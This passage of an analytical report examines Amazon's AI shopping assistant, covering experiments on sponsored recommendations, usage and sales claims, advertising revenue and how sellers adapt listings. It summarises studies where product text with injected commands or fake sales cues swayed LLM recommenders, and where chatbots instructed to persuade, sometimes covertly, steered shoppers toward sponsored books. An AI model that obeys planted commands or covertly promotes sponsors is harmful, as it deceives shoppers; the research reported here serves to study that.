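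If AI answers leave less room for advertisements, sellers' costs could therefore depend on whether Amazon raises other fees. The model is less reliable on the details because it assumes that shoppers can accurately judge how much they would like each product they consider, and that Amazon keeps ranking organic listings in the same way. An assistant that describes and selects products could undermine both assumptions. In the model, shoppers and sellers did best with some sponsored listings, but fewer than the usual 12.

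### An experiment that hid Amazon's brands

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, ran an experiment on Amazon's website from outside the company. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers in the United States through Facebook in 2023 and paid them to install a browser extension. The extension removed Amazon's own brands, such as Amazon Basics, from search results and other pages for one random group, removed a random set of products for a second group, and left the site unchanged for a third.

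The participants first chose products such as batteries, socks and paper towels for a wish list, and a prize scheme gave them a reason to choose seriously. The extension then tracked their shopping for eight weeks. People who couldn't see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times but far fewer reviews. They didn't search more, look at more products or spend more time at other online shops.

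This suggests that shoppers tend to choose from the products on a page without looking for what is missing, and they might treat a short list of AI picks the same way. But hiding one company's batteries leaves dozens of others, while an AI answer may include only five. Amazon's brands also made up only about 2.5% of the products in these people's order histories. The extension worked only in Chrome on a computer, so the results may not hold for people who shop on their phones.

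The experiment measured choices and browsing, so Farronato and colleagues used a model to estimate the effect on shoppers' welfare. In the model, removing Amazon's brands reduced consumer surplus in the categories studied by 5.4%, or $0.17 per search. Higher prices for other products accounted for only about a tenth of the loss.

In an earlier version of the study, from December 2024, Farronato and colleagues also tested whether Amazon ranks its own brands higher than they deserve. If it did, shoppers should choose those brands less often than other products in the same position, but the researchers found no sign of this. In the 2025 version, they add that moving Amazon's brands down the page would slightly reduce consumer surplus, because some shoppers particularly like those brands. Fradkin took a job at Amazon in August 2025, after the team had completed the research.

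### Irrelevant details that sway AI recommendations

An LLM that recommends products may respond to details unrelated to what the shopper wants. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, tested this in shopping, recruitment and the review of academic papers. In the shopping test, one product met every requirement in the query, while each alternative missed exactly one, such as the preferred brand. The researchers then added a misleading cue to one alternative and checked whether the model switched to it.

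The cues included marketing phrases such as "Flash Sale: 90% OFF" and "Only 1 Left", invented sales figures, and a made-up prestigious brand. The researchers also moved the weaker product to the start or end of the list, padded its description, added irrelevant text, or inserted a command telling the model to choose it. The models, which included GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, often chose the weaker product even though they could identify the better one.

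The products were closely matched on purpose, since a model is unlikely to recommend a terrible product because of a sale banner. The results therefore apply best to choices among similar products, which are common on Amazon. Some of the cues would be reasonable to use in real life. If Amazon's records showed that 10,000 people bought a kettle last month, that would be useful to a shopper, but the figure in the test was false. The models' settings also allowed some random variation, so not every changed answer was a response to the cue.

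Instructions from the company that runs an assistant can also strongly affect what it recommends. In an earlier experiment, most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative after being gently instructed to favour it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested ways for users to avoid this. The most effective prompt, which asked for a table, cut the rate of sponsored recommendations by a factor of about 47 across ten open-source models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. Amazon's side-by-side comparisons may offer similar protection because they show prices next to each other, but a shopper has to ask for one or know which products to compare.

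### Forty people shopping with Rufus

In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 participants to complete two shopping tasks each with Rufus, Amazon's own assistant. They then gave an LLM a profile of each participant and had it repeat the tasks, to see whether simulated shoppers could replace real ones in tests of shopping assistants.

The simulated shoppers took about as many turns as the people and usually reached the same decision on whether to buy, with an F1 score of 0.9. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, but it can be high just because most people decided to buy. If 82% of the human sessions ended in a decision to buy, a program that always bought would also score 0.9.

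Only about 2% of the simulated shoppers chose the same product as the person they were imitating. Two people with similar tastes might also choose different products, but the result is a reason for companies to be cautious about using simulated shoppers to predict what customers will choose. However, the simulated shoppers and the participants gave similar ratings for the relevance and coherence of Rufus's replies.

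The study provides little evidence about whether Rufus changed what people bought. All participants used it, so there was no comparison group shopping from plain listings, and the researchers set the tasks.

### Whether people notice advertising in a chatbot's answers

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on this question. The researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose one book from a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle titles. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

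| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

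Participants chose sponsored books about as often with a chatbot (26.8%) as on a search page (22.4%), and the difference could easily be chance. The share rose sharply only when the researchers told the chatbot to promote those books. The models then praised the sponsored books, but praise wasn't the best predictor of what participants chose. They were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added caveats to the alternatives or described them perfunctorily. An audit that records only which products an assistant names would miss these differences in how it describes them.

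The experiment suggests that a sponsored lamp shown with its usual picture and title may have a modest effect in a conversation with Amazon's assistant. A sponsored prompt could have a larger effect, since the assistant writes the reply about the advertised product. The difference depends on whether Amazon instructs the assistant to sell the product or just to answer the question, and Amazon has not published those instructions.

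The labels had surprisingly little effect, but the experiment doesn't show that they are useless. The drop from 61.2% to 55.5% has a margin of error of nearly seven percentage points, so labels might have reduced the rate by as much as 12 points or not at all. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers ran the unlabelled version in January and the labelled one in February, instead of assigning groups to both at the same time.

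Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded were no more likely to do so than the others. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept the book was about five percentage points lower. Most didn't change their minds, but the book was worth only a few dollars. People might care more if they learned the same thing about an expensive mattress.

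*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which people made a hypothetical choice between two products after talking to a GPT-4-based assistant that subtly favoured one of them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. The effect was only somewhat weaker among people who noticed the steering. About 61% noticed, compared with 22% in the similar condition of Salvi and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a bias is easier to spot when there are only two products.

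A warning that a chatbot intends to persuade may work better than a product label. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) randomly divided 1,500 people into three groups. Before a conversation, one group saw a label saying they would be talking to an AI, another saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them, and the third saw neither. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion. The AI label added little information, since 98% of those who saw no label also recognised that they had been talking to a chatbot.

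This result seems to conflict with Salvi and colleagues' finding, because their labelled condition also warned participants that the chatbot would promote some products. The wording may matter, since "sponsored" describes a product, while a statement that the chatbot is trying to persuade you describes its advice. People also have to take in the warning. In the 2026 experiment, 79% of those shown the disclosure reported remembering it, but so did nearly 30% of those shown none, so recall probably overstates how many people paid attention.

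There is less evidence on trust. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) includes a survey of 48 people from April 2025, in which 31 called advertisements in chatbot answers unacceptable and two called them acceptable. Many worried about hidden influence. Most participants had probably not yet encountered such advertisements, and the survey did not test whether a label would change their trust. *LLMAdBench* (2026) uses a more careful design, with four versions of an answer that differ only in where the advertisement appears, each with and without a label. But it measures which version people prefer, and people may dislike an advertisement that still persuades them.

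### The experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would randomly assign Amazon customers to see either AI answers or plain listings for several months. Amazon's software would identify which queries qualified for an answer in both groups, so the analysis could compare the same kinds of search and exclude the many searches, such as "bananas", that never produce one. The main outcome would be everything each customer bought on Amazon, because a sale that follows an AI answer may replace one that would have happened later.

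The researchers would also divide sellers by size before the test and record each group's sales. If the assistant favoured products with thousands of reviews, total sales could rise by 2% while small sellers lost money. A third group of customers could get AI answers without advertisements, which would separate the effect of the advice from that of the paid placements.

Even this design has a weakness, because Amazon's organic ranking depends partly on sales. If AI answers made one mattress popular, it would also rise in the plain listings, making the two groups more alike. Keeping the AI group small or testing only some product categories at a time would limit the problem. A short test would also miss how sellers would rewrite their listings if Amazon gave AI answers to everyone.

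Randomized tests of AI sales agents are practical. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) describes an experiment that ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. It randomly assigned visitors to either an AI sales agent or no agent and compared revenue per visitor. But each agent worked from a single site's catalogue, so the design can't show how sales move between competing sellers in one shop. Researchers outside Amazon could hide AI text with a browser extension, as Farronato and colleagues hid brands, but a desktop browser extension doesn't work in Amazon's phone app.

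That leaves Amazon, which also has enough customers for such a test. If shoppers' spending varied as much as it did in Fang and colleagues' nine-day search experiment, a test of the same length would need nearly 30 million people to reliably detect a 1% change in sales. Measuring the change for small sellers alone would probably take more people, since those sellers account for only part of what each customer spends.

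## What Amazon's usage, sales and advertising figures show

Amazon regularly tells investors how many customers use the assistant, how much they spend and how much advertisers pay. Amazon's figures show that hundreds of millions of customers have used the assistant at least once, but not how much more those customers buy because of it. Amazon's advertising revenue grew unusually slowly in the third quarter of 2026, the first full quarter with the new search bar. A change in the date of Prime Day explains part of the slowdown, but probably not all of it.

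### How many customers use the assistant

In October 2025, Amazon reported that 250 million customers had used Rufus that year, and in February 2026 it put the full-year total at more than 300 million. The latest figure, from 29 October 2026, is more than 400 million customers in the previous 12 months, as Constantin reports.

| Published | Customers | Period | Interactions compared with a year earlier |
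|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 250 million | 2025 to date | Up 210% |
| February 2026 | More than 300 million | All of 2025 | Not given |
| July 2026 | No total; active users "close to doubling" | Second quarter of 2026 | "Up over 5x" |
| October 2026 | More than 400 million | Past 12 months | Up 570% |

The last two totals overlap, since both include the Christmas shopping season of 2025. For more than half of the later period, until 13 May 2026, the product was still called Rufus. The total of 400 million is more than the population of the United States, so it almost certainly includes customers in other countries, who had only Rufus until November. Far fewer people could have had a question answered in the new search bar.

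In its financial results, Amazon defines a customer as an account that has placed an order, so a family that shares an account counts once. In a yearly total, someone who asked the assistant one question also counts the same as someone who uses it every day.

The interaction figures better reflect how often people use the assistant. A 570% increase means 6.7 times as many interactions as a year earlier. In the second quarter, interactions rose at least fivefold while active users nearly doubled, so the average user had at least two and a half times as many interactions. Customers may have found more reasons to use the assistant, or it may have appeared in more places.

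### Whether an answer in the search bar counts as use

Amazon does not define "use" or "interaction" in these statements. For Rufus, the terms probably meant that a customer had opened the chatbot and asked something. Their meaning is less clear for the new search bar because customers can now get generated text without opening a chatbot.

Someone who types "Compare Kindles" has asked for a comparison, so it seems fair to count the answer as use of Alexa for Shopping, even if the person has never heard of it. But if Amazon also counts people who search for an air fryer and scroll past an AI overview they didn't request, its figures partly measure how often it displays generated text. They would rise whenever Amazon showed overviews for more searches, even if nobody read them.

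The timing weakly suggests that Amazon doesn't count every overview as an interaction. The new search bar was available for about half of the second quarter and all of the third, but growth in interactions rose only from "over 5x" to 6.7 times. If every overview counted, a bigger jump would be likely, because ordinary searches probably far outnumber conversations with the assistant. But Amazon had been testing overviews before May, and growth abroad could hide a jump in the United States.

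### Why users buy more often than other shoppers

In November 2025, Amazon wrote that customers who consult the assistant are over 60% more likely than others to buy something on the same visit. This figure compares people who chose to use the assistant with people who didn't, so the gap can appear even if the assistant has no effect.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 sessions and an assistant that changes nobody's decision. In 400 sessions the shopper is ready to buy, and half of these end in a purchase. In the other 600 the shopper is only browsing, and 5% end in a purchase. Shoppers who are ready to buy have more questions about particular products, so 30% of them use the assistant, compared with 10% of the browsers.

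| | Sessions with the assistant | Purchases | Sessions without it | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to buy | 120 | 60 | 280 | 140 |
| Browsing | 60 | 3 | 540 | 27 |
| Total | 180 | 63 (35%) | 820 | 167 (20%) |

Shoppers who use the assistant buy in 35% of sessions and other shoppers in about 20%, so the assistant's users are about 72% more likely to buy. That difference is larger than Amazon's figure of 60%, yet the shop would make the same 230 sales if it removed the assistant.

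The gap disappears among shoppers with the same intentions. Of those ready to buy, half of the users and half of the non-users made a purchase. Amazon can't observe intentions directly, but it can see related signs, such as recent searches and items already in the cart. It has not said whether the 60% figure accounts for any of them.

The length of a visit could have a similar effect. Someone who spends 40 minutes in the store has more time to ask a question and to find something to buy than someone who leaves after one minute. Other differences would narrow the gap. People who ask where their parcel is may count as users even though they didn't come to buy, and people who ask for advice may be less sure what they want.

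The assistant may still increase purchases, but the effect could be well below 60%. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, a chatbot increased sales by 16.3%.

### Why users spend more per order

In July 2026, Amazon reported that US customers who use Alexa for Shopping spend on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. By October the figure was 50%, according to *Amazon CEO says shopping agents like Meta's Muse 'not great'* (Herrera, 2026).

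The products people ask about could explain much of this. A shopper is more likely to want advice on a $900 laptop than on a $12 phone case, and the laptop is a larger order with or without the advice. The assistant can also fill a cart with the products a customer regularly buys, which may combine several small orders into one. A customer who used to place six $30 orders a month and now places four $45 orders spends 50% more per order but still spends $180 a month.

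Amazon describes a comparison of customers, not orders, so the figures could include orders that users of the assistant placed without consulting it. Amazon also doesn't say what period either percentage covers, so the rise from 40% to 50% could come from a change in who uses the assistant or in what they were buying.

### What "incremental annualised sales" means

The most ambitious claim is that Rufus helped deliver "nearly $12 billion in incremental annualized sales" in 2025. Incremental sales are those that would not have happened without the assistant, so this claim, unlike the two comparisons above, is about cause. Amazon did not define the term or explain the calculation in its February results announcement.

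The best available account, Smith's (2025) *Amazon says its AI shopping assistant Rufus is so effective*, concerns an earlier estimate of more than $10 billion. Smith reports that Amazon based it on an internal measure called "downstream impact", which tracks purchases that result from using the chatbot, including those made up to seven days later. Amazon probably calculated the $12 billion in the same way, but it has not confirmed this.

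Counting purchases over seven days includes sales that a same-day count would miss, such as a tent that someone asks about on Monday and buys on Saturday. But a regular customer is also likely to buy something unrelated within a week, such as dog food. Smith does not explain whether Amazon leaves out unrelated purchases, or how it removes those that customers would have made anyway. In the example with 1,000 sessions, 63 purchases followed a use of the assistant and none were incremental.

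The $12 billion is also an annualised figure, which normally means that a company has scaled up sales from a shorter period to a full year, so it is not necessarily the amount that Rufus added during 2025. An extra $1 billion in December, for example, would give $12 billion a year even if Rufus had added much less in the spring. PPC Land describes the figure more cautiously than Amazon, as purchases that customers "might not have made" without Rufus, and notes that the calculation depends on assumptions about behaviour and attribution.

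Older research on Amazon shows how much attributed activity can differ from incremental activity. Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015), in *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, studied the products that Amazon recommends on other products' pages. They used nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people and looked for products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended beside them did not. In those cases, the recommendations probably caused any extra clicks they received.

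A study of more than 4,000 products found that at least 75% of the clicks on Amazon's recommendations would probably have happened anyway, for example through search. If Amazon simply counted what people bought after using Rufus, its $12 billion figure could be too high by a similar proportion. But the 75% can't be applied directly to that figure, because the study measured clicks on a much older feature and Amazon may already have subtracted the purchases it expected without Rufus.

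Amazon's researchers do have methods for estimating what customers would have done otherwise. More, Kotwal and colleagues (2024), in *Double Machine Learning at Scale to Predict Causal Impact of Customer Actions*, estimate the effects of hundreds of customer actions across hundreds of millions of customers. In its simplest form, double machine learning uses one model to predict a customer's spending from past behaviour and another to predict whether the customer will take the action. It then compares what the models failed to predict:

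Y − E[Y | X] = θ (D − E[D | X]) + ε

Here Y is spending, D is whether the customer took the action, X is the customer's recorded history and ε is random error. If customers whose history didn't predict that they would use the assistant also spend more than predicted, the method treats this link, θ, as the effect of the assistant.

This would give the right answer in the example if X showed who was ready to buy, but not if a customer had decided over dinner to buy a tent and nothing in Amazon's records reflected the decision. *Valuing an Engagement Surface using a Large Scale Dynamic Causal Model* (2024), also from Amazon, uses billions of customer actions to estimate the sales value of a feature whose functions include answering customers' questions. It too relies on observed behaviour instead of random assignment. Amazon has not said whether it used either method for Rufus.

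The $12 billion is not implausible for a company of Amazon's size. It equals about $40 for each of the 300 million customers who used Rufus in 2025, or about 2% of the $588 billion in net sales from Amazon's North American and international segments, which exclude its cloud division. The percentage is rough because net sales include only Amazon's fees on third-party sellers' goods, but the $12 billion may include the full price of those goods, part of which went to the sellers.

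Amazon's internal profit forecasts were much smaller. According to Smith, Business Insider reported in April 2025 that planning documents projected Rufus would indirectly contribute over $700 million in operating profit that year and $1.2 billion by 2027. Those projections included income from ads in the chatbot's answers, so they don't show how much profit Amazon expected from extra purchases alone.

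### Advertising revenue and the move of Prime Day

Excluding currency effects, Amazon's advertising revenue grew 22% year over year in each of four quarters, then 26% in the next quarter and 12% in the one after. The third-quarter figures come from *Amazon ad revenue growth drops to 11% after Prime Day moves to June* (Rijo, 2026).

| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Growth over a year, without currency effects |
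|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $13.92 billion | 19% |
| Q2 2025 | $15.69 billion | 22% |
| Q3 2025 | $17.70 billion | 22% |
| Q4 2025 | $21.32 billion | 22% |
| Q1 2026 | $17.24 billion | 22% |
| Q2 2026 | $19.81 billion | 26% |
| Q3 2026 | $19.64 billion | 12% |

Amazon blamed "timing anomalies", mainly Prime Day's new date but also unspecified "other timing factors". Prime Day took place entirely in the third quarter in 2025. In 2026 Amazon held it in June in most large countries, so the advertising that sellers bought for the event there moved from the third quarter to the second.

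Amazon also reported in October 2026 that its total sales growth for the quarter would have been about four percentage points higher without the shift. Adding four points to advertising growth would bring it to only 16%. But the shift could have reduced advertising growth by more than four points, because sellers may compete especially hard for shoppers' attention during Prime Day.

The second and third quarters together include Prime Day in both years, so combining them avoids having to guess how much its move affected growth. Combined revenue rose 18%, from $33.4 billion in 2025 to $39.4 billion in 2026, or between 18% and 19% without currency effects. The move of Prime Day therefore explains why the two quarters looked so different, but growth across both was still three or four points below the earlier 22%, a difference of a little over $1 billion in revenue.

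Sales of the goods that Amazon itself sells online grew by just 2% in the third quarter, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese report on the earnings call (鲍, 2026). Over the second and third quarters combined, they grew by about 8%, close to the 8% or 9% of the three quarters before that. The timing of Prime Day is enough to explain the dip in this growth, but not the whole dip in advertising.

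Some of the remaining difference may come from those unnamed factors. Growth also tends to slow as a business gets larger, and advertisers spent $78 billion with Amazon in the 12 months to September. AI answers may also have contributed by leaving less room for sponsored listings, but these figures don't show whether they did.

The fourth quarter should give a clearer comparison because Prime Day falls outside it in both years. Amazon expects advertising growth "in the high teens", which is close to the combined figure and below the 22% of a year earlier. If that forecast is right, growth has slowed for reasons other than Prime Day's timing.

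### Whether outside shopping agents caused the slowdown

Jassy told analysts that outside agents, whose users don't see Amazon's advertisements, did not cause the weak quarter. The timing supports his claim for Meta's Muse, which Meta released in early September, less than a month before the quarter ended, and Amazon blocked that month.

Muse was also small compared with Amazon. Herrera reports that more than 10 million people had set it up by late October, over a quarter of its users shopped with it, and the average purchase was just over $200. If 2.5 million people each made one purchase of that size, they would have spent about $500 million across all shops. Amazon's North American segment alone had net sales of $112.9 billion in the third quarter.

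Jassy's statement doesn't cover two other ways AI assistants could affect advertising on Amazon. Someone might ask ChatGPT which mattress to buy, then search Amazon for that model and pay little attention to the sponsored alternatives. Those advertisers would lose a potential customer even though no agent made the purchase. Amazon's own assistant could also affect the advertisements around it, but Jassy was talking about outside agents.

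Analysts are more worried about the next few years than about a single quarter. Morgan Stanley estimates that AI shopping agents could account for 10% to 20% of US online spending by 2030, according to a Reuters report summarised in *AI shopping agents threaten Amazon and Walmart's lucrative advertising businesses* (Sunil, 2026). Amazon's advertising also grew at its slowest rate in nearly four years, according to the data company LSEG. Constantin reports that Justin Post of Bank of America sees Muse as a test for Amazon.

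Dan Marc, chief executive of the advertising platform Footprints AI, told Reuters he expects Amazon and Walmart to offer larger discounts and sign their biggest advertisers to multiyear contracts. If Amazon does this, its reported revenue could stay steady for some time after advertisers begin to lose interest. These forecasts do not contradict Jassy's claim that outside agents had little effect in 2026.

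### Why total advertising revenue hides the effect on search

Amazon reports advertising revenue as a single total and doesn't publish the amount that comes from search. The 2025 total of $68.6 billion also includes other advertising, such as commercials on Prime Video, so reports that treat all of it as search spending are wrong. Modern Retail reports that most of Amazon's advertising revenue comes from paid placements in search results, which implies more than $34 billion, but the figure could be anywhere between that and a little under the total.

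Amazon's total advertising revenue doesn't show how much search advertising grew. The total rose from $17.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $19.6 billion a year later. Suppose search brought in $13 billion of the earlier total. It might then have grown to $14.4 billion, with all other advertising at $5.2 billion. Or it might not have grown at all, while other advertising rose by 40% to $6.6 billion. Strong growth in video advertising is quite possible, because Prime Video showed its first season of NBA basketball in 2025–26.

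A separate figure for search would help, but it would still combine the number of clicks with the price per click. If AI answers reduced clicks on sponsored listings by 5% and competition for the remaining places raised the price by 5%, Amazon's revenue would hardly change, but sellers would pay about the same for fewer visitors. Charges for sponsored prompts, which began in March 2026, could also offset some of the revenue lost from fewer clicks elsewhere.

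Any effect of the new search bar would be hard to find in Amazon's worldwide advertising revenue, because only US customers had it in the third quarter and many of their searches still produced an ordinary list. If US search advertising made up half of that revenue, a tenth of that half came from searches with AI answers, and the answers cut revenue from those searches by 20%, Amazon would lose 1% of its advertising revenue, or about $200 million a quarter. That is far less than the amount that shifted when Prime Day changed dates.

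## What third-party sellers report and how they adapt

Amazon's advertising revenue can grow steadily while individual sellers gain or lose a lot of business, so the company's totals are a poor guide to how any one seller is doing. Some sellers blame the assistant for lost sales. Others are rewriting their listings in the hope that it will recommend their products.

### The complaint about the shopping cart

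Before the new search bar launched, a brand owner posting as Seller_sFmjpoQ8knrS0 in the Amazon Seller Forums thread *Is Rufus undermining Amazon sellers?* described a "dramatic drop in sales" and shoppers abandoning their carts. The seller went through the store as a customer and found that Rufus offered to show alternatives once the product was in the cart. The seller was spending thousands of dollars a month on advertising to get shoppers to that point.

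The thread drew 26 replies. In the top eight that moderators left in place, three sellers linked Rufus to lost sales or cancelled orders. One of those three blamed cheap copies for losses on a few products and the economy for most of the decline in the rest. Another seller reported no change in sales. The others discussed Amazon's motives, the quality of Rufus, the timing and how to adapt.

The seller who questioned the timing pointed out that Rufus had reached US customers about a year and a half earlier, which dates the thread to around the start of 2026. This is a fair objection to blaming the launch, but a weaker one to blaming the cart offer, which Amazon could have added later.

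The complaint is good evidence that Rufus made the offer, because the seller saw it, but poor evidence of how many sales sellers lose because of it. Sellers with falling sales have more reason to post than those with steady sales. When a shopper accepts an alternative, another seller gains the sale and may never learn where it came from.

The brand owner could partly check the theory with a dashboard Amazon offers brand owners, which counts how often shoppers who found a product through search added it to their cart and how often they bought it. Suppose a product goes from 1,000 cart additions and 300 purchases a month to 1,000 and 240. More shoppers are now leaving after adding it to their cart, as the complaint predicts. If the new figures are 800 and 240, the share who complete the purchase is still 30%, and the loss occurs before shoppers add the product to their cart. A rival's discount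 could also cause the first pattern, so that pattern would support the complaint without proving it.

In another reply, a company that sells beef said it had noticed no change in sales. But it had received a one-star review from a customer who said Rufus had lied about whether the meat was ground or sliced.

### Reports since May 2026

Accounts from after the change mostly describe sellers' fears. Business2Community reported that sellers on Amazon's forums expected lower returns on advertising, and that at least one high-volume advertiser warned that the products the software selected could override paid placements. It noted that these were individual concerns, not measured effects.

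Agencies that manage many sellers' accounts are better placed to notice a pattern, but have had trouble confirming one. In Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* from summer 2026, Will Haire of the agency BellaVix said he was seeing more long searches, such as "best coffee maker under $100", in Amazon's reports. He thinks people may be getting used to writing longer prompts for AI, but he can't prove it. He also reminds clients that most searches are still traditional.

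Envision Horizons, another agency, has commissioned two surveys about AI and shopping, but they are about shoppers, not sellers. A survey of randomly chosen sellers, with sales records from before and after 13 May, would be better evidence than a forum thread because it would include sellers who noticed no change.

### Amazon's advice and what sellers do

In late 2024, Mehta told Modern Retail that he didn't think brands needed to do anything different for Rufus. He said up-to-date, factual product information mattered most. A year later, Modern Retail's *Marketplace Briefing* (2025) reported that Amazon had nothing to add.

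Amazon's general advice on search is more detailed. In *Prime Day Prep*, a forum post from May 2026, Manny_Amazon told sellers to match their listings to what customers want, fill in every available field, add synonyms to the hidden search terms and upload videos. Manny_Amazon also promised a later instalment on "Rufus insights" but didn't explain what they were.

Many sellers used to fill their titles with keywords. Josh Blyskal of Profound, a startup that sells AI search optimisation, gives the example of a chocolate box whose title strings together words such as "gift", "valentines day", "dark", "milk" and "candy". The new title might be "Valentine's Day milk & dark chocolate, 12-piece heart box", and the description might include phrases such as "great for kids".

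The idea is to give the assistant facts it can connect to a shopper's question. If someone asks for a gentle shampoo for a sensitive scalp, a language model can infer that a fragrance-free one may suit, even if the product's title doesn't mention scalps. But the model has to find "fragrance-free" somewhere. Ryan Walker, head of retail at the marketing agency PMG, therefore advises brands to supply details they may have ignored, such as dimensions, compatibility and uses.

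Some sellers are changing more than their listing text. IQBar, which makes plant-based protein bars, is displaying the word "fiber" prominently on its packaging and product images because Rufus can read text in pictures. It is also keeping some prices just below round numbers, despite slightly higher costs from tariffs, partly because people ask Rufus what they can buy for under $20. One seller in the cart thread uses influencers who earn a commission and says they have led Rufus to recommend its products, but gave no figures.

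Much of this fits Amazon's advice, since a listing with a missing dimension is incomplete for any reader. But "great for kids" is closer to advertising than to fact. Another seller in the thread feared that people would manipulate Rufus as they had manipulated Amazon's search, with keyword stuffing and paid reviews. The worry is reasonable, since marketing phrases swayed other models in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

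### Shorter titles and item highlights

In summer 2026, Amazon also cut the maximum length of listing titles to 75 characters in every category except media. The previous limit was 250, according to MerchantSpring's *Amazon Is Rewriting Your Titles. The Real Story Is Bigger* (2026). A new field, Item Highlights, gives sellers another 125 characters for details such as materials and recommended uses.

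A seller could now use the title "Waterproof cycling backpack, 20 litres, black" and put "Fits a 15-inch laptop, reflective strips, for commuting in the rain" in the highlights. Both are searchable and appear in search results. Amazon's *Updates to improve your product titles begin on July 27* (2026) says the change is meant to fit titles on phone screens and does not mention the assistant. MerchantSpring still recommends using the highlights for facts that the assistant could use, such as whether a jacket is waterproof.

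If a title is still too long, Amazon gradually replaces it with one written by its AI, after giving brand owners 14 days to review the replacement. Kessler (2026) reports that Amazon postponed the start of enforcement from late July to 3 August and changed how it displays the highlights on 10 August.

The announcement drew 190 replies on the forum. One seller warned that buyers of industrial parts rely on titles for sizes, materials and fittings, and would have to open many more listings to find the right part. Another found the AI suggestions reflected no knowledge of the products. Others, including one who had found the first few suggestions "not bad", got an error message when they tried to fill in the new field. Ten days after the original deadline, Alasdair McLean-Foreman, chief executive of the seller software company Teikametrics, called the results a mixed bag.

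Sellers can address part of the complaint about industrial parts by listing the fitting in the highlights field. But they now have to check text from one of Amazon's AI tools, because Amazon's shopping assistant may later treat that text as fact.

### Whether rewriting works

Most of the published results come from companies that sell the service.

| Reported result | Who reports it | Comparison group |
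|---|---|---|
| One confectionery brand's sales up 58% in a year | Profound, which sells AI search optimisation | Products without rewritten listings |
| Median revenue gains of up to 20% | Pattern, which sells e-commerce services | None described |
| Search visibility up 8% on average for six brands | Mars Wrigley, a client of the AI search firm Azoma | None described |
| Sales of slow-moving products doubled, traffic up as much as 35% | DigishopGirl Media, an advertising agency | None described |
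| Conversions up 20–35% | Seller Labs, which sells software to sellers | None described |

The first four results appear in Modern Retail's December article. The last comes from Seller Labs' *How to Optimize Amazon Listings for Rufus AI*, which also offers a discount on the company's software.

Profound's test is the strongest of these, but the article does not give the sales growth of the other products. If their sales grew by 40%, rewriting would explain at most 18 of the 58 percentage points, assuming the two groups were otherwise alike. They may not have been, since a brand might rewrite its most promising listings first. Both groups also belong to the same brand, so a shopper who buys a chocolate box with a rewritten listing instead of one without increases the measured effect but not the brand's total sales.

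The doubled sales are even harder to interpret, because products chosen because they are selling badly often recover somewhat anyway, and a rise from five sales a month to ten is also a doubling. Mars Wrigley's figure measures visibility, and the 40% increase Amazon reports from its own AI listing tools is in "listing quality", so neither is a sales figure.

None of these results separates the assistant's effect from that of ordinary search, and a clearer listing could persuade shoppers on its own. The best evidence is still Fang and colleagues' experiment, in which new descriptions clearly raised sales only where the old ones were very short. That finding is closer to Amazon's modest advice than to the consultants' promises.

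Filling in a thin listing also takes little time. Amazon quotes Jason Hunt of Campcraft Outdoors, a family business in Kentucky, who used to spend an hour on a listing and now generates the content in under 15 minutes. There is much less reason to pay a consultant to rewrite a listing that is already complete.

### Whether small sellers gain or lose

The assistant could help small sellers who struggle to rank well in search. Search rank depends heavily on past sales, and Marketplace Pulse notes that companies spend their advertising budgets to produce those sales. A seller without sales therefore has trouble ranking high enough to get them. In Autopilot's audit, however, two in five of the assistant's picks were not on the first page of results. Waters, writing for a company that sells software to advertisers, argues that a low rank won't count against a product with a good page and strong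 reviews.

The pessimistic view is that an answer includes only a few products, nearly always with high ratings, and gives the other sellers no explanation.

Suppose a new cycling backpack has 30 reviews averaging 4.1 out of 5 and appears on the third page of results for "backpack", where few shoppers will see it. If someone asks for a waterproof backpack for cycling to work with a 15-inch laptop, the assistant could still recommend it because the listing covers each requirement, and almost any resulting sale would be one the seller would otherwise have missed.

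The backpack's rating could easily keep it from being picked. Its 30 reviews add up to 123 stars, an average of 4.1, and two more one-star reviews would bring a simple average down to 125/32, or about 3.9. None of the picks in the audit had a rating below 4.0. A market leader with 12,000 reviews and the same 4.1 average would need more than 400 one-star reviews to fall below 4.0. A couple of reviews like the one about the beef could therefore matter a great deal to a new product.

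The backpack's 30 reviews may also be too few. Products that Rufus recommended in 2024 typically had about 3,000. The assistant may not require that many, since popular products collect reviews anyway, but there is little evidence that it often recommends products with so few. MerchantSpring suggests using Amazon Vine, a programme that helps new products get reviews.

The effect also depends on how customers found the backpack before. A seller who paid for a place on the first page has more to lose than one who never advertised, because paid placement is one of the few ways to get a new product noticed, and the seller loses it if an AI answer replaces that page.

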